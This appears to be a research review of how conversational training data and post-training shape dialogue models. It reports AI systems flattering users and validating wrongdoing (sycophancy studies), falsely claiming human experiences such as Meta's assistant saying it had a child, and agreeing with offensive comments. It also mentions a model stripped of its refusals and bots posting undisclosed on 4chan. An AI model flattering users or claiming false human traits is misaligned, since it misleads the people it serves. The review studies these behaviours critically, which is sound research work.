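Single exchanges produced most of the improvement from fine-tuning. Adding them raised the self-comparison score by 10.1 points, compared with 11.8 for eight-turn conversations. A second turn helped a little more, but four or eight turns brought no clear further gain. With preference tuning, single exchanges raised the score by 3.9 points, and four-turn conversations, the best version, raised it by 7.9. Each score comes from one evaluation run, so the differences between two, four and eight turns may be noise. Longer conversations also contain more text, which may explain even the gain from the second turn.

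Graf and colleagues made their training conversations in two ways. In one, a model wrote related or reworded requests independently, and the team stacked them before the original request, so no user turn responded to the assistant's previous answer. In the other, a model played the user and responded to the assistant by changing the instructions, asking for clarification or building on the answer. A model fine-tuned on the stacked requests alone scored slightly higher on the benchmark than one fine-tuned on a mixture of both (42.9% against 41.9%). Fine-tuning may therefore have taught the model more about coping with earlier text than about taking part in an exchange. The benchmark can't distinguish these two skills well, because its final requests never depend on the earlier turns.

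Fine-tuning also lowered MMLU scores by 3.5 to 7 points, with the largest drop after training on single exchanges, whereas preference tuning left them almost unchanged. The judge only decided which answer was better, so its scores can't identify changes in disposition, such as whether a losing model had become curt, repetitive or too agreeable by the eighth turn.

### Asking before answering

A model's disposition to check what the other person means depends directly on turns. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) compared how often models and people do three things that help speakers understand each other: ask follow-up questions, acknowledge what the other person said, and ask for clarification. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write replies in existing human conversations and counted each behavior.

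GPT-3.5 asked 64.3% fewer follow-up questions than people did and acknowledged the other speaker 83.4% less often. In two of the three sets of conversations, one about emotional support and one about persuasion, it never asked for clarification. It also used these acts at different points in the conversation than people did. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, its agreement with people on placement was about 0.11 for follow-ups and acknowledgements and almost zero for clarification. GPT-4 also used fewer of these acts than people did in the emotional support conversations.

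These models are now old. The study also compared finished products, so it can't show which part of their training was responsible. Single-exchange training data is a plausible cause, and Graf and colleagues note that open post-training recipes still consist mainly of it. If a training example ends after one reply, a clarifying question looks like a failure to answer, because the example doesn't include the better answer the question would have led to.

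*CollabLLM* (2025) uses a reward that accounts for how a reply affects later turns. Suppose a user asks for a wedding speech without saying whose wedding it is. A judge who sees only the next message might give a generic speech 6 out of 10 and a question about the couple 2 out of 10. If the judge instead scores the speech the user ends up with, the generic speech might lead to a 7 and the question to a 9. These numbers are invented, but they show how the ranking of two replies can reverse when the reward covers more of the conversation. Because the method changes the training signal, its success wouldn't show that conversational text alone teaches a model to ask questions.

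Scoring a reply by its consequences requires the conversation that follows it. Collecting this from real users is slow and expensive, so another model often has to play the user, and assistant models are bad at that role.

### Learning the user's side of a chat

Developers normally train a chat model to produce only the assistant's replies. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) instead trained models to predict the user's messages, using 384,336 conversations between people and ChatGPT from the public WildChat collection. The resulting model, UserLM-8b, started from the base version of Llama 3 8B, which had no assistant training.

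For every conversation, GPT-4o wrote a short description of what the user wanted, without the details. The model learned to write the user's opening message from that description, then each later user message from the description and the conversation so far. After the assistant's last reply, it learned to produce a special token that ends the conversation, so a conversation with three user messages gave four training examples.

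The team tested how well the model had learned to write like users by measuring its perplexity on conversations from PRISM, a separate collection. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a value of 7 is about equivalent to choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Given the user's goal, UserLM-8b had a perplexity of 7.4 on the users' messages, compared with 36.3 for the assistant version of Llama 3 8B and 40.9 for the original pretrained model.

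Naous and colleagues measured the variety of opening messages by how little their vocabulary overlapped. UserLM-8b scored 94.6% and real users scored 94.0%, while GPT-4o, instructed to act as a user, scored 74.4%. UserLM-8b was also better at revealing a request over several messages and at ending conversations. Earlier researchers had found that assistants playing users rarely end a conversation.

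Two further tests measured whether a model playing the user stays in that role. In the first, the user has asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. A model that slips back into being an assistant will supply it. In the second, the assistant can't answer and suggests a different subject. A model that is too accommodating will accept the suggestion, whereas a person who wanted the answer would probably insist. The team reports that its user models kept to their role and their goal better than the assistant models did. These differences in disposition concern the agreeable, helpful habits that post-training normally encourages.

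When GPT-4o helped a simulated user with coding and mathematics problems, it succeeded 74.6% of the time if another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% if UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues regard the lower figure as more realistic. The drop alone doesn't prove that, since a confusing user would also lower the score, but the perplexity and variety results support their view.

The team also trained user models from the assistant versions of Llama, and these predicted real users less well than models trained from the pretrained versions. Naous and colleagues conclude that a pretrained model is neutral enough for post-training to turn it into either a user or an assistant. This fits the persona account, in which pretraining supplies many possible speakers and later training selects one. The result also suggests that assistant training leaves traces that more than a million examples of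 user behaviour don't fully remove.

Even so, the comparison doesn't isolate the speaker's role. GPT-4o and the Llama assistants had different training data from UserLM-8b, and users' messages differ from assistants' in length, spelling, tone and purpose. Researchers could keep the conversations constant by training a second copy of the same pretrained Llama on the assistant's half of the same WildChat conversations. They could then separate role from wording by swapping the speaker labels on some exchanges without changing the words.

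## Comparing dialogue models with the conversations they were trained on

If the conversations a dialogue model was trained on are known, researchers can compare the model's replies with the human ones without training another model. They annotate what each human reply does, such as agreeing or giving an opinion. They then have the model reply to the same or similar messages, annotate its replies by the same rules, and see which habits appear in both. This doesn't prove that the conversations caused a shared habit, because the comparison doesn't include a model trained on other text.

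Several of the studies below date from 2021 and 2022. Their dialogue models are long obsolete, but the link between training data and behaviour was more direct then. Developers trained some of these models largely on Reddit comments or crowdworkers' chats, and did far less post-training than they do for today's assistants.

### Agreeing with offensive comments

*Just Say No* (Baheti, Sap and colleagues, 2021) used 2,000 Reddit threads from 2019. Offensive comments are rare in a random sample, so the team took half of the threads from forums known for toxic content. They also chose half of the 2,000 threads because a classifier had flagged the last comment as offensive. Two models then each added a reply to every thread. DialoGPT had 345 million parameters and was trained on 147 million Reddit comment threads. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and much broader training data, and its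 prompt described the text as a conversation between people on Reddit.

Five crowdworkers per thread marked each comment as offensive or safe, and as agreeing with, disagreeing with or neutral towards every earlier comment. Of the human replies to offensive comments, 41.62% agreed with the comment, compared with 12.89% of the human replies to safe comments. Both models were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one, which is the same tendency the Reddit users showed, but weaker.

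Baheti and colleagues suggest that people hesitate to engage with an offensive comment unless they agree with it. In a hypothetical example, 100 people read such a comment and 10 agree with it. Five of those 10 reply, as do seven of the 90 who disapprove. Five of the 12 replies, or about 42%, then express agreement, although only 10% of readers agreed. This selection effect among people could become a disposition in a model, because the training text includes the 12 replies but no record of the 88 people who stayed silent, and a chatbot normally has to answer.

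The explanation is plausible but untested, since the threads don't show who read a comment without replying. Readers of a toxic forum may also simply share the views expressed there. The team ran its own classifiers on 5 million threads and found that, throughout a six-month period, users agreed with offensive comments about three times as often as with safe ones. But the classifier was poor at recognising agreement, so this check adds only modest support.

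The human labels have a similar weakness. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when raters agree no more than by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly, was only 0.22 for stance (whether a reply agreed, disagreed or was neutral) and 0.42 for offensiveness. Raters chose the same stance label 85.1% of the time, but most replies were neutral, so many of those matches could be chance. Raters found the models' replies harder to label than the human ones, partly because about a quarter of DialoGPT's replies made no sense in context.

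The researchers counted a reply as agreeing if at least two of the five raters said it agreed. These combined labels closely matched those of one annotator who labelled 40 threads with particular care. Random mistakes would also tend to shrink the gap between 42% and 13% rather than create it. A systematic mistake would be more serious, for instance if raters tended to see agreement whenever one rude comment followed another.

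### What a filter for offensive phrases left behind

DialoGPT's developers filtered its training data to remove threads containing offensive phrases. Of its 179 offensive replies, 6 (3.35%) contained a term from a list of profanities, compared with 39.59% of GPT-3's offensive replies and 66.47% of Reddit users'. DialoGPT wrote fewer than half as many offensive replies as GPT-3, but it was still more likely to agree with offensive comments than with safe ones.

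A list of forbidden phrases can't catch a reply such as "so true", which is offensive only because of what it answers. Removing whole threads deletes that reply when the comment above it is vulgar, but people can insult a group without vulgar language, and those exchanges stay in the data. The comparison doesn't isolate the filter's effect, because nobody trained a second DialoGPT on unfiltered threads. Even so, it shows that a developer could check a model for swearing, find almost none, and miss its tendency to agree with offensive comments.

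Facebook's Blender had more polite training data. Its developers pretrained it on 1.5 billion Reddit comment threads, then fine-tuned it on about 5,000 friendly conversations between crowdworkers. Baheti and colleagues used 250 offensive threads to compare Blender, DialoGPT and a version of DialoGPT that they had fine-tuned on replies a classifier had classified as safe and neutral. Two annotators labelled the models' replies and agreed with each other much more than the crowdworkers who labelled the earlier replies had.

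| Model | Offensive replies (%) | Agrees (%) | Disagrees (%) | Neutral (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 26.0 | 21.2 | 7.2 | 71.6 |
| Blender | 13.6 | 26.0 | 14.4 | 59.6 |
| DialoGPT fine-tuned on safe, neutral replies | 18.4 | 17.2 | 8.4 | 74.4 |

Blender was the least offensive model and also the one that agreed most, often with an opening such as "I know right?". But it took a side more often in general, and it also disagreed twice as often as DialoGPT. When the models took a side, Blender agreed 64% of the time and DialoGPT 75%.

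The fine-tuning experiment gives clearer evidence that removing offensive language doesn't remove agreement with offensive comments. When the researchers fine-tuned DialoGPT on replies selected only for being safe, its rate of agreement with such comments rose from 13.8% to 18.4%, according to their classifier. The rate fell, to 9.0%, only when they also selected for replies that were neutral toward the preceding comment.

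### Opinions and unsupported facts

*On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022) applied the same design to factual accuracy. It examined three datasets of conversations in which crowdworkers discussed a topic with a source passage in front of them. Two linguists labelled a reply as a hallucination if any part of it went beyond the passage, even if it was true. Most of the human replies met this strict definition. The researchers then fine-tuned three models on each dataset, and the linguists labelled the models' replies too.

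| Replies written by | Wizard of Wikipedia (%) | CMU-DoG (%) | TopicalChat (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 62.0 | 66.5 | 63.9 |
| GPT-2 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 79.0 |
| DoHA | 68.5 | 72.5 | 78.0 |
| CTRL | 36.0 | 67.0 | 65.2 |

Between 51% and 62% of the hallucinated human replies, depending on the dataset, disclosed something about the speaker, such as an opinion, a feeling or a personal experience. This is normal in conversation, where someone chatting about a film will mention having seen it with a sister, whatever is in the source passage. People also added outside facts, some true and some false. The hallucinated replies of GPT-2 and DoHA, a model designed to make better use of the source passage, were also mainly disclosure, even though the models had no opinions or personal experiences to disclose.

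Both models went beyond their passages more often than people did, so they amplified the habit as well as copying it. Dziri and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including biases from earlier training on internet text and the way the models sampled words. Those biases could explain the rise from 62.0% to 81.2% in GPT-2, so it needn't have come from the dialogues. The study didn't fine-tune the same model on only the supported replies, which would have shown how much of the rise came from the dialogues.

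The exception is CTRL, a version of GPT-2 trained with special tokens to steer it towards objective, supported statements. On Wizard of Wikipedia, it hallucinated much less often than people did. But the linguists judged 42.0% of its replies uncooperative, compared with 8.5% of the human ones. This was mostly because CTRL copied large parts of the passage without responding to what the other speaker had said. People in these conversations had often responded to each other by talking about themselves, so training that discouraged personal talk also made the model worse at responding to the other speaker.

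### Claims that only a person could truthfully make

A machine that repeats ordinary small talk will sooner or later claim to have a body or a family. Gros, Li and Yu (2022), in *Robots-Dont-Cry*, took about 100 two-message exchanges from each of nine sources and asked crowdworkers whether a machine could truthfully have given the second message. They judged these shares impossible:

| Source | Impossible for a machine |
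|---|---|
| Descriptions that crowdworkers receive to play a character | about half |
| Blender's replies to people | about a third |
| Casual chats between crowdworkers playing characters | about 30% |
| Reddit | about 20% |
| Chats based on Wikipedia articles | about 14% |
| Bookings and similar tasks | almost none |

The pattern matches the purpose of the conversations. People who are getting to know each other talk about their lives, while someone booking a table for a customer has little reason to. But the conversations also differ in topic, so the comparison can't show whether purpose or topic explains the pattern.

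Blender's developers trained it on a mixture similar to several of these sources, and its replies contained impossible claims about as often as the most personal chats did. The rate was higher than in Reddit or the Wikipedia chats, which could mean that the model amplified the pattern. But the samples were small and the ratings noisy. When Gros and colleagues reviewed 215 of the raters' explanations for low ratings, they found 80 too unclear to classify.

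The team also tested whether an instruction could prevent such claims. They told GPT-3 it was an AI assistant and gave it 40 messages, chosen because earlier replies to them had received low ratings. About 17% of its answers still made claims that would be impossible for a machine, with an error range of 8% to 25%.

*Mirages. On Anthropomorphism in Dialogue Systems* (Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier analysis in which a quarter of dialogue systems' responses claimed human abilities or activities, such as eating or having relatives. In April 2024, the Associated Press reported that Meta's AI assistant had posted in a private Facebook group for Manhattan mothers that it had a child in the New York City school district. It apologised when members challenged it.

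The assistant may have learned to make this claim from parents' forums, where people usually answer a question about schools by describing their own child's experience, but nobody has shown this. Meta hasn't published the assistant's full training data, and there is no comparison with a version trained without such forums. The discussion itself may have been enough to produce the claim, because the most likely next comment in a thread full of parents is one from another parent. Any large language model could predict that without having seen many parenting forums. In either case, the assistant's post-training should have prevented the claim, so it may have been at fault.

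### Assistants and Reddit's verdicts

Current assistants go through extensive post-training, so they can depart from their source conversations as well as copy them. The Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole offers a way to measure this. Posters describe a conflict from their own point of view and ask whether they were in the wrong, and commenters reply with a verdict, often a blunt one. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave eight assistants 2,000 posts whose top comment blamed the poster and 2,000 whose top comment didn't. Sycophancy is excessive agreement with users or flattery of them, and the test, ELEPHANT, measures a social form of it in which a model protects the user's self-image.

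On average, the assistants cleared 42% of the posters whom Reddit users had blamed. One poster had left bags of rubbish hanging from a tree in a park without bins. The top commenter said that visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o praised the poster's intention to clean up.

The 42% can't be compared with a human rate, because the researchers chose posts that had a comment blaming the poster, and a second group of commenters would also have cleared some of these posters. A better comparison is with the opposite error, since the assistants blamed about 25% of the posters whom Reddit had cleared. An inconsistent but unbiased judge should make both errors about equally often, so the gap between 42% and 25% suggests that the assistants are biased towards the user. One exception was Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which cleared only 18% of the blamed posters and blamed 47% of the others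 when it had to give a one-word verdict.

Cheng and colleagues also used 3,027 requests for personal advice that they hadn't selected by verdict. The assistants offered emotional validation in 76% of their replies, compared with 22% for people. The assistants used hedged or indirect language in 87%, compared with 20%, and accepted the user's framing of the problem in 90%, compared with 60%. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 assistants affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when users mentioned manipulating or deceiving someone.

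Newer assistants still behave this way. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) gave ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 1,000 of the posts whose writers Reddit had judged to be at fault. They also used 1,000 pairs of accounts describing the same conflict from each side, and counted how often a model told both people that they weren't at fault. This is the fairest of the tests, because telling both people that is inconsistent whether or not Reddit's verdict was right.

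Klem and Peters ran every test through both the consumer app and the developer programming interface (API). Across all measures combined, sycophancy was more common in the app for three of the four assistants. For ChatGPT, the rate was 81.6% in the app and 63.6% through the API. DeepSeek differed most on the paired conflicts, but in the opposite direction, clearing both people in 43.0% of pairs in the app and 82.3% through the API. They couldn't identify the cause, but the companies add their own instructions and other controls to the apps. If those explain the differences, the way a company deploys a model can change this behaviour by tens of percentage points without further training.

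Reddit's verdicts aren't a moral standard, since the commenters are strangers on a forum for passing judgement, and a friend might reasonably be gentler. But a study of what models learn from conversation only needs the verdicts to represent one community's norm, and the assistants clearly don't follow that norm.

### When the difference appears in training

The comparison between assistants and commenters doesn't show whether the models never learned the forum's bluntness or learned it and later lost it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) ran the same tests on three open models whose developers had published versions from each stage of training. The table shows how often the models emotionally validated posters whom Reddit had blamed. The human replies did so 6.7% of the time.

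| Model | Pretrained, all replies (%) | Pretrained, coherent replies (%) | After fine-tuning on example replies (%) | Released model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 6.8 | 14.4 | 61.4 | 52.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.1 | 19.6 | 74.0 | 82.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 10.3 | 18.0 | 55.6 | 52.6 |

The pretrained models' validation rates are close to Reddit's 6.7% partly because fewer than half of their replies were coherent and relevant, and garbled replies don't offer validation. Among the coherent replies, validation was two to three times as common as on Reddit, but still far below the rates of 56% to 74% after fine-tuning. Preference tuning, which came next, raised the rate for OLMo and lowered it for the other two, so flattery learned from ratings can't fully explain the results for these models. However, AI systems that had already been through preference tuning wrote many of the fine-tuning examples.

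This is the best evidence that post-training can override a source's norm, because it compares versions of the same model on the same posts. But Yang and colleagues don't show that the pretrained models had learned this forum's norm in particular. Meta hasn't published the pretraining data of the Llama model underlying Tülu, and all three pretrained models received the posts as plain questions. They might have been blunter, or at least more coherent, if the posts had been formatted as Reddit threads.

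Other forms of sycophancy were present before post-training. The pretrained models accepted the poster's framing in 82% to 90% of replies, compared with 65% for people and 74% to 92% for the released models. One-word verdicts are useless for measuring sycophancy in pretrained models, because SmolLM3 almost always blamed the poster and OLMo almost never did, whatever the post said.

In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested how 741 versions of models from 30 training histories respond to pressure from a user. They wrote a moral verdict into the assistant's side of a conversation, then had the user state the opposite opinion or make a neutral remark. Before post-training, most models were already more likely to abandon the verdict after the opposite opinion than after the neutral remark. Post-training then strengthened or weakened this tendency, typically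 by 11 percentage points.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) also finds that pretrained models defer to a claim in the prompt, but that when a user objects to an answer they have already given, they rarely drop it. According to Huang and Cai, that study tested correct answers that the models had produced themselves, whereas their own method supplied the answer, right or wrong. The results may differ because a model more easily gives up an answer that it didn't produce.

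A pretrained model's behavior also no longer reflects web text alone. Before OLMo 3 7B's developers added instruction data late in pretraining, an opposing opinion raised the chance that the model would abandon its verdict by 24 percentage points more than a neutral remark did. Within 2,000 training steps of the addition, that difference had grown to 59 points. Researchers who use such a model as the baseline in a before-and-after comparison will attribute to forums and web pages some habits that came from text written to train assistants.

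## Models fine-tuned on a single platform

Developers who fine-tune a model on posts from one platform know exactly what text they added, which is rarely true of pretraining. But the posts combine the platform's conversational structure with its subject matter and tone. Posts on 4chan's politics board, for example, are anonymous and carry no votes, but they are also mostly political and often hateful.

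### A 4chan-trained assistant with better scores

In 2026, a developer using the name SicariusSicariiStuff released Assistant_Pepe, a family of assistants trained partly on 4chan data. The developer wanted them to be more helpful and better at "shitposting" (crude, provocative joking) but less positive. SicariusSicariiStuff's *Assistant_Pepe_70B* (2026) reports that the largest version scored about 35 on a measure of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 30.87 for Llama 3.1 70B, the assistant it started from. It also ranked first among models of its size on UGI, a benchmark for uncensored models. The developer believes these results strengthen the case, already debated on Reddit, for using 4chan as training data.

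They are weak support for it, because the report lacks three things:

- A control dataset. Nobody trained the same Llama model for equally long on, say, chatty Reddit posts, so the gain might come from any informal text.
- A published mixture. Without knowing how much of the training text came from 4chan and what else was in it, readers can't credit the gain to 4chan.
- A benchmark that doesn't reward willingness to answer. UGI's overall score favours models that answer questions others refuse, so a model can climb the ranking by losing its refusals without learning anything.

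The developer chose the model from several competing variants. Some were better at coding, but the developer released the one that seemed best at lateral thinking, based on two trick questions that it answered correctly on the first try. One asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. With several variants and only two questions, one variant could easily have answered both correctly by luck.

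The 32B version, trained on the same data, usually got both questions wrong and never got both right. Its developer, SicariusSicariiStuff, calls it obviously less smart than the 70B version (*Assistant_Pepe_32B*, 2026). It was fine-tuned from a Qwen model, so its size or its base model could explain the difference. Either way, the data alone didn't produce the claimed gain in reasoning.

The reduced positivity isn't evidence about anonymity either, because the developer deliberately gave the models a negative bias. According to *Assistant_Pepe_8B* (2026), a description by Featherless, which hosts the model, the smallest version started from an "abliterated" assistant, one already modified to remove its refusals. Anyone comparing it with an ordinary assistant would therefore wrongly attribute its readiness to answer to the 4chan data.

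### Opposite results from the same board

In 2022, the machine-learning researcher and YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on posts from 4chan's politics board. The dataset contained over 134 million posts from a period of three and a half years, according to *Automated Trolling*. Kilcher then had bots post more than 30,000 of the model's messages on the board without telling its users, which many AI researchers condemned. The platform that hosted the model later disabled access to it.

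GPT-4chan reproduced the offensive style of the 4chan board it was fine-tuned on. More surprisingly, ykilcher's model card, *GPT-4chan*, reports that the model did significantly better than GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

frzr-labs' *Yotsuba*, a 2026 model, got the opposite result with a cleaned version of the same dataset. Its developers continued the pretraining of Qwen 2.5 7B on more than 2 million threads. They numbered the posts in each thread and kept the markers that show which post a reply answers, so this model saw more of the conversational structure than most. Its scores fell on 11 of the 13 tests that measure accuracy, including these:

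| Test | Qwen 2.5 7B | Yotsuba | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 56.33 | 48.54 | −7.79 |
| Minerva (advanced mathematics) | 36.30 | 27.78 | −8.52 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.83 | 75.89 | −3.94 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 74.25 | 72.44 | −1.81 |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 36.28 | 37.50 | +1.22 |

frzr-labs suggests that conspiracy theories and satire made the model worse at selecting facts. That can't explain why nearly the same posts raised GPT-4chan's score.

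The way TruthfulQA works helps explain the conflict. Its questions have popular wrong answers, such as that cold weather causes colds, so in the multiple-choice version a model that has absorbed popular beliefs does worse than one that answers at random. The Gradient (2022), an online magazine about AI, points out that GPT-J, GPT-3 and GPT-4chan all scored below chance. If fine-tuning made GPT-J lose some misconceptions and answer more randomly, its score would rise. Training it on random strings of characters might raise it further.

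Suppose each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%, and fine-tuning turns a quarter of a model's answers into guesses. A model that scored 20% would rise to 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 25, or about 21%. One that scored 60% would fall to about 51%. The same damage can therefore raise an old model's score and lower a newer one's.

Guessing can't be the whole explanation for Yotsuba, because it would also have sharply lowered the model's MMLU score. Qwen 2.5 may have learned from its developers' carefully selected data to avoid popular misconceptions, then partly lost that habit when it was trained on ordinary people's posts. GPT-J had less of this habit to lose. Nobody has tested this explanation.

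TruthfulQA also has a version in which the model writes its own answers. GPT-4chan's score improved there too, but the test counts any answer that asserts nothing false as truthful, including refusals, expressions of uncertainty and true but irrelevant statements. The Gradient suggests that GPT-4chan may have gained points by straying from the question, and notes that its answers were probably unlike the text used to train the model that graded them.

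Neither 4chan model had a control trained on other posts. In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) show how much such a control can change the interpretation. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 14B, an assistant, at three strengths on about 232,000 posts from Moltbook, a site resembling Reddit where AI agents write nearly all the posts. They then repeated this with an equally large sample from Reddit. In the table, "One true answer" is the share of questions for which the model ranked the single true option highest. "Several true answers" is the share of probability the model gave to true options, the measure that frzr-labs used for Yotsuba.

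| Training text | Strength | One true answer (%) | Several true answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.6 | 56.4 |
| Moltbook | Low | 23.1 | 41.2 |
| Moltbook | Medium | 21.2 | 41.0 |
| Moltbook | High | 18.7 | 37.1 |
| Reddit | Low | 20.9 | 39.4 |
| Reddit | Medium | 21.3 | 39.3 |
| Reddit | High | 21.4 | 40.1 |

Training on the two sites lowered truthfulness by similar amounts, about twice the drop that 4chan caused in Yotsuba. Moltbook is also mild, with anger as the main emotion in only 63 posts. A drop on TruthfulQA therefore doesn't require hostile or anonymous writers. It doesn't require exchanges between writers either, since Brach and colleagues trained on Moltbook's opening posts without the comments. They didn't train a control model on ordinary web text, so the cause could be social media posts in general or the fine-tuning itself.

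Yotsuba's scores are also weak evidence of its disposition. Its developers report that it consistently reproduces the board's tone and slang, yet on a test of whether a model prefers stereotyped sentences, the rate at which it did so rose only from 66.5% to 68.9%. They also kept many threads whose posts respond to images, although the training data didn't include the images. Without them, a sensible reply can look unrelated to the post it answers. A model trained on such threads might learn that replies needn't follow from what came before, and become less coherent for reasons unrelated to anonymity.

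### Reddit and Twitter in political discussion

Churina and Jaidka (2024), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Noisy Data for Political Argument Generation and Post Guidance*, compared platforms more directly. They fine-tuned the now-obsolete GPT-3.5 Turbo on political posts from Reddit, and separately on a mixture of posts from Reddit and Twitter. They then gave each model keywords from posts it hadn't seen and asked for a comment. An automatic classifier scored both the comments and the human posts from 0 to 1 for several qualities.

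| Quality | Human posts, Reddit | Human posts, Reddit and Twitter | Model tuned on Reddit | Model tuned on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Compassion | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Curiosity | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Affinity | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Toxicity | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

The model tuned on Reddit alone was more respectful, compassionate and curious than the one tuned on both platforms. But the Reddit posts already had these qualities, and the differences between the models are somewhat smaller than the differences between their training data. The simplest explanation is that each model imitated the tone of its examples.

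Toxicity doesn't follow the pattern, because the Reddit model scored slightly higher. For both models, fine-tuning affected toxicity more than the choice of platform did. When Churina and Jaidka showed GPT-3.5 a few example posts instead of fine-tuning it, its toxicity scores were only 0.06 to 0.08. Fine-tuning raised them to about the level of human posts.

The study also counted expressions of agreement and disagreement in a small set of comments based on Twitter posts. The human comments contained 12 of each. GPT-3.5 produced none when prompted without examples and four of each after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model took sides more often but showed no preference for agreeing or disagreeing, though the sample is too small to rule one out.

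The comparison can't isolate the effect of any platform rule. It has no results for a model tuned on Twitter alone, and the mixed dataset had about three times as many posts as the Reddit one. Twitter also has a length limit, and its users may discuss different political subjects. A Reddit-tuned model that sounds more compassionate might have learned that tone from longer comments, friendlier forums or the choice of posts in the dataset.

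### Communities within one platform

Comparing communities on the same site keeps the site's general rules constant. In *RedditPersona*, Ghaffari, Goodarzi and colleagues (2026) collected more than 16 million comments from 112 subreddits (Reddit's forums) about life and well-being in cities. They grouped the users in five ways, including by subreddit, by similar writing, and by who replied to whom. For each grouping, they trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, for a model with about 3 billion parameters. Each adapter covered the ten largest groups, and the prompt specified which group the model should write as a member of.

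They then trained a classifier to predict the group from the words in the model's replies. Its F1 score was 0.262 for subreddits, 0.167 for groups based on reply links and 0.132 for groups based on similar writing, compared with about 0.1 for random guessing. The model therefore learned more recognisable differences between subreddits than between circles of people who talk to each other.

Topic may explain much of this. The classifier used only vocabulary, and a reply in a cycling forum will mention bicycles no matter who writes it. The prompt also included the original post, so even an untuned model's replies might reveal the subreddit, but Ghaffari and colleagues didn't report a comparison with one. People who often reply to each other might share habits that individual words don't show, such as how readily they disagree.

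Their measurements of tone suggest that Reddit as a whole had a larger effect than how it was divided. They compared the mix of positive and negative sentiment in the model's replies with the mix in human comments. The difference was 0.302 before fine-tuning, 0.090 after fine-tuning on all the groups together, and between 0.067 and 0.113 after fine-tuning on separate groups.

Users of a single network can also differ a great deal. In *The Silicon Society Cookbook*, Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues (2026) trained models to behave like people in simulated social networks. They used BluePrint, a dataset of posts from Bluesky, a network similar to Twitter. They grouped the users in the dataset into 25 clusters by what they wrote, liked and reposted, then trained a separate adapter on each cluster for each of four models.

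To see whether this made the models' opinions more human, they used SimBench, which compares the probability a model gives each survey answer with the share of people who chose it. A perfect match scores 100, and treating every answer as equally likely scores 0. The spread in the table is the standard deviation across the 25 adapters.

| Model | Before | Average after | Change | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
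| Qwen 2.5 7B, an assistant | −34.87 | −26.87 | +8.00 | 11.90 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −3.42 | 1.78 | +5.20 | 4.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.06 | 1.14 | +1.20 | 4.51 |
| Minitaur 8B | 13.23 | 12.46 | −0.77 | 1.56 |

Three of the models improved, but their scores remained poor. Minitaur, which other researchers had already trained to predict human behaviour, got slightly worse. In every model except Gemma, the spread between adapters was larger than the average change. All the adapters learned from Bluesky, with the same length limit and kinds of feedback, so which users a model learned from often mattered more than the platform.

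The assistant improved the most, perhaps because it had the most flaws to correct. Before fine-tuning, the simulated users based on Qwen began in complete agreement on two of the three survey questions, although each had a different persona description. Fine-tuning on almost any varied human text might have reduced this agreement, but Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues didn't train a model on other text to check.

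In simulations where agents read and answered each other's posts, tuned Qwen agents changed their survey answers more often than untuned ones, at an average rate of 0.210 compared with 0.057. When they changed their answers, tuned agents joined the majority about half the time, and untuned agents about a quarter of the time. However, overall agreement fell slightly among the tuned agents and stayed almost the same among the untuned ones, so these results don't establish that social media teaches conformity. The tuned agents also came from 25 different adapters, so their opinions were more varied to begin with. The comparison therefore shows the effect of adding varied agents, which can't be attributed to likes, reposts or reply links.

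### Different amounts of 4chan in pretraining

The most carefully controlled work on 4chan data added the posts during pretraining. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B (about a billion parameters) from scratch. They kept the amount of ordinary web text from C4 constant and added posts from 4chan's politics board, taken from the dataset Kilcher had used. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in five-point steps, and they trained two models at each share with different random seeds.

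The researchers tested whether a model that had seen more toxic text would be easier to make polite afterwards. They gave each model 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of harmless and hateful statements about minority groups, and an automatic classifier rated the toxicity of its continuations from 0 to 100. They also measured each model's loss on ordinary web text, where lower is better, to check that the treatments hadn't damaged its general ability.

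| Treatment | Toxicity, no 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |
| Fine-tuning on example replies | 39.3 | 2.68 | 37.6 | 2.71 |
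| Preference tuning | 38.9 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 2.73 |

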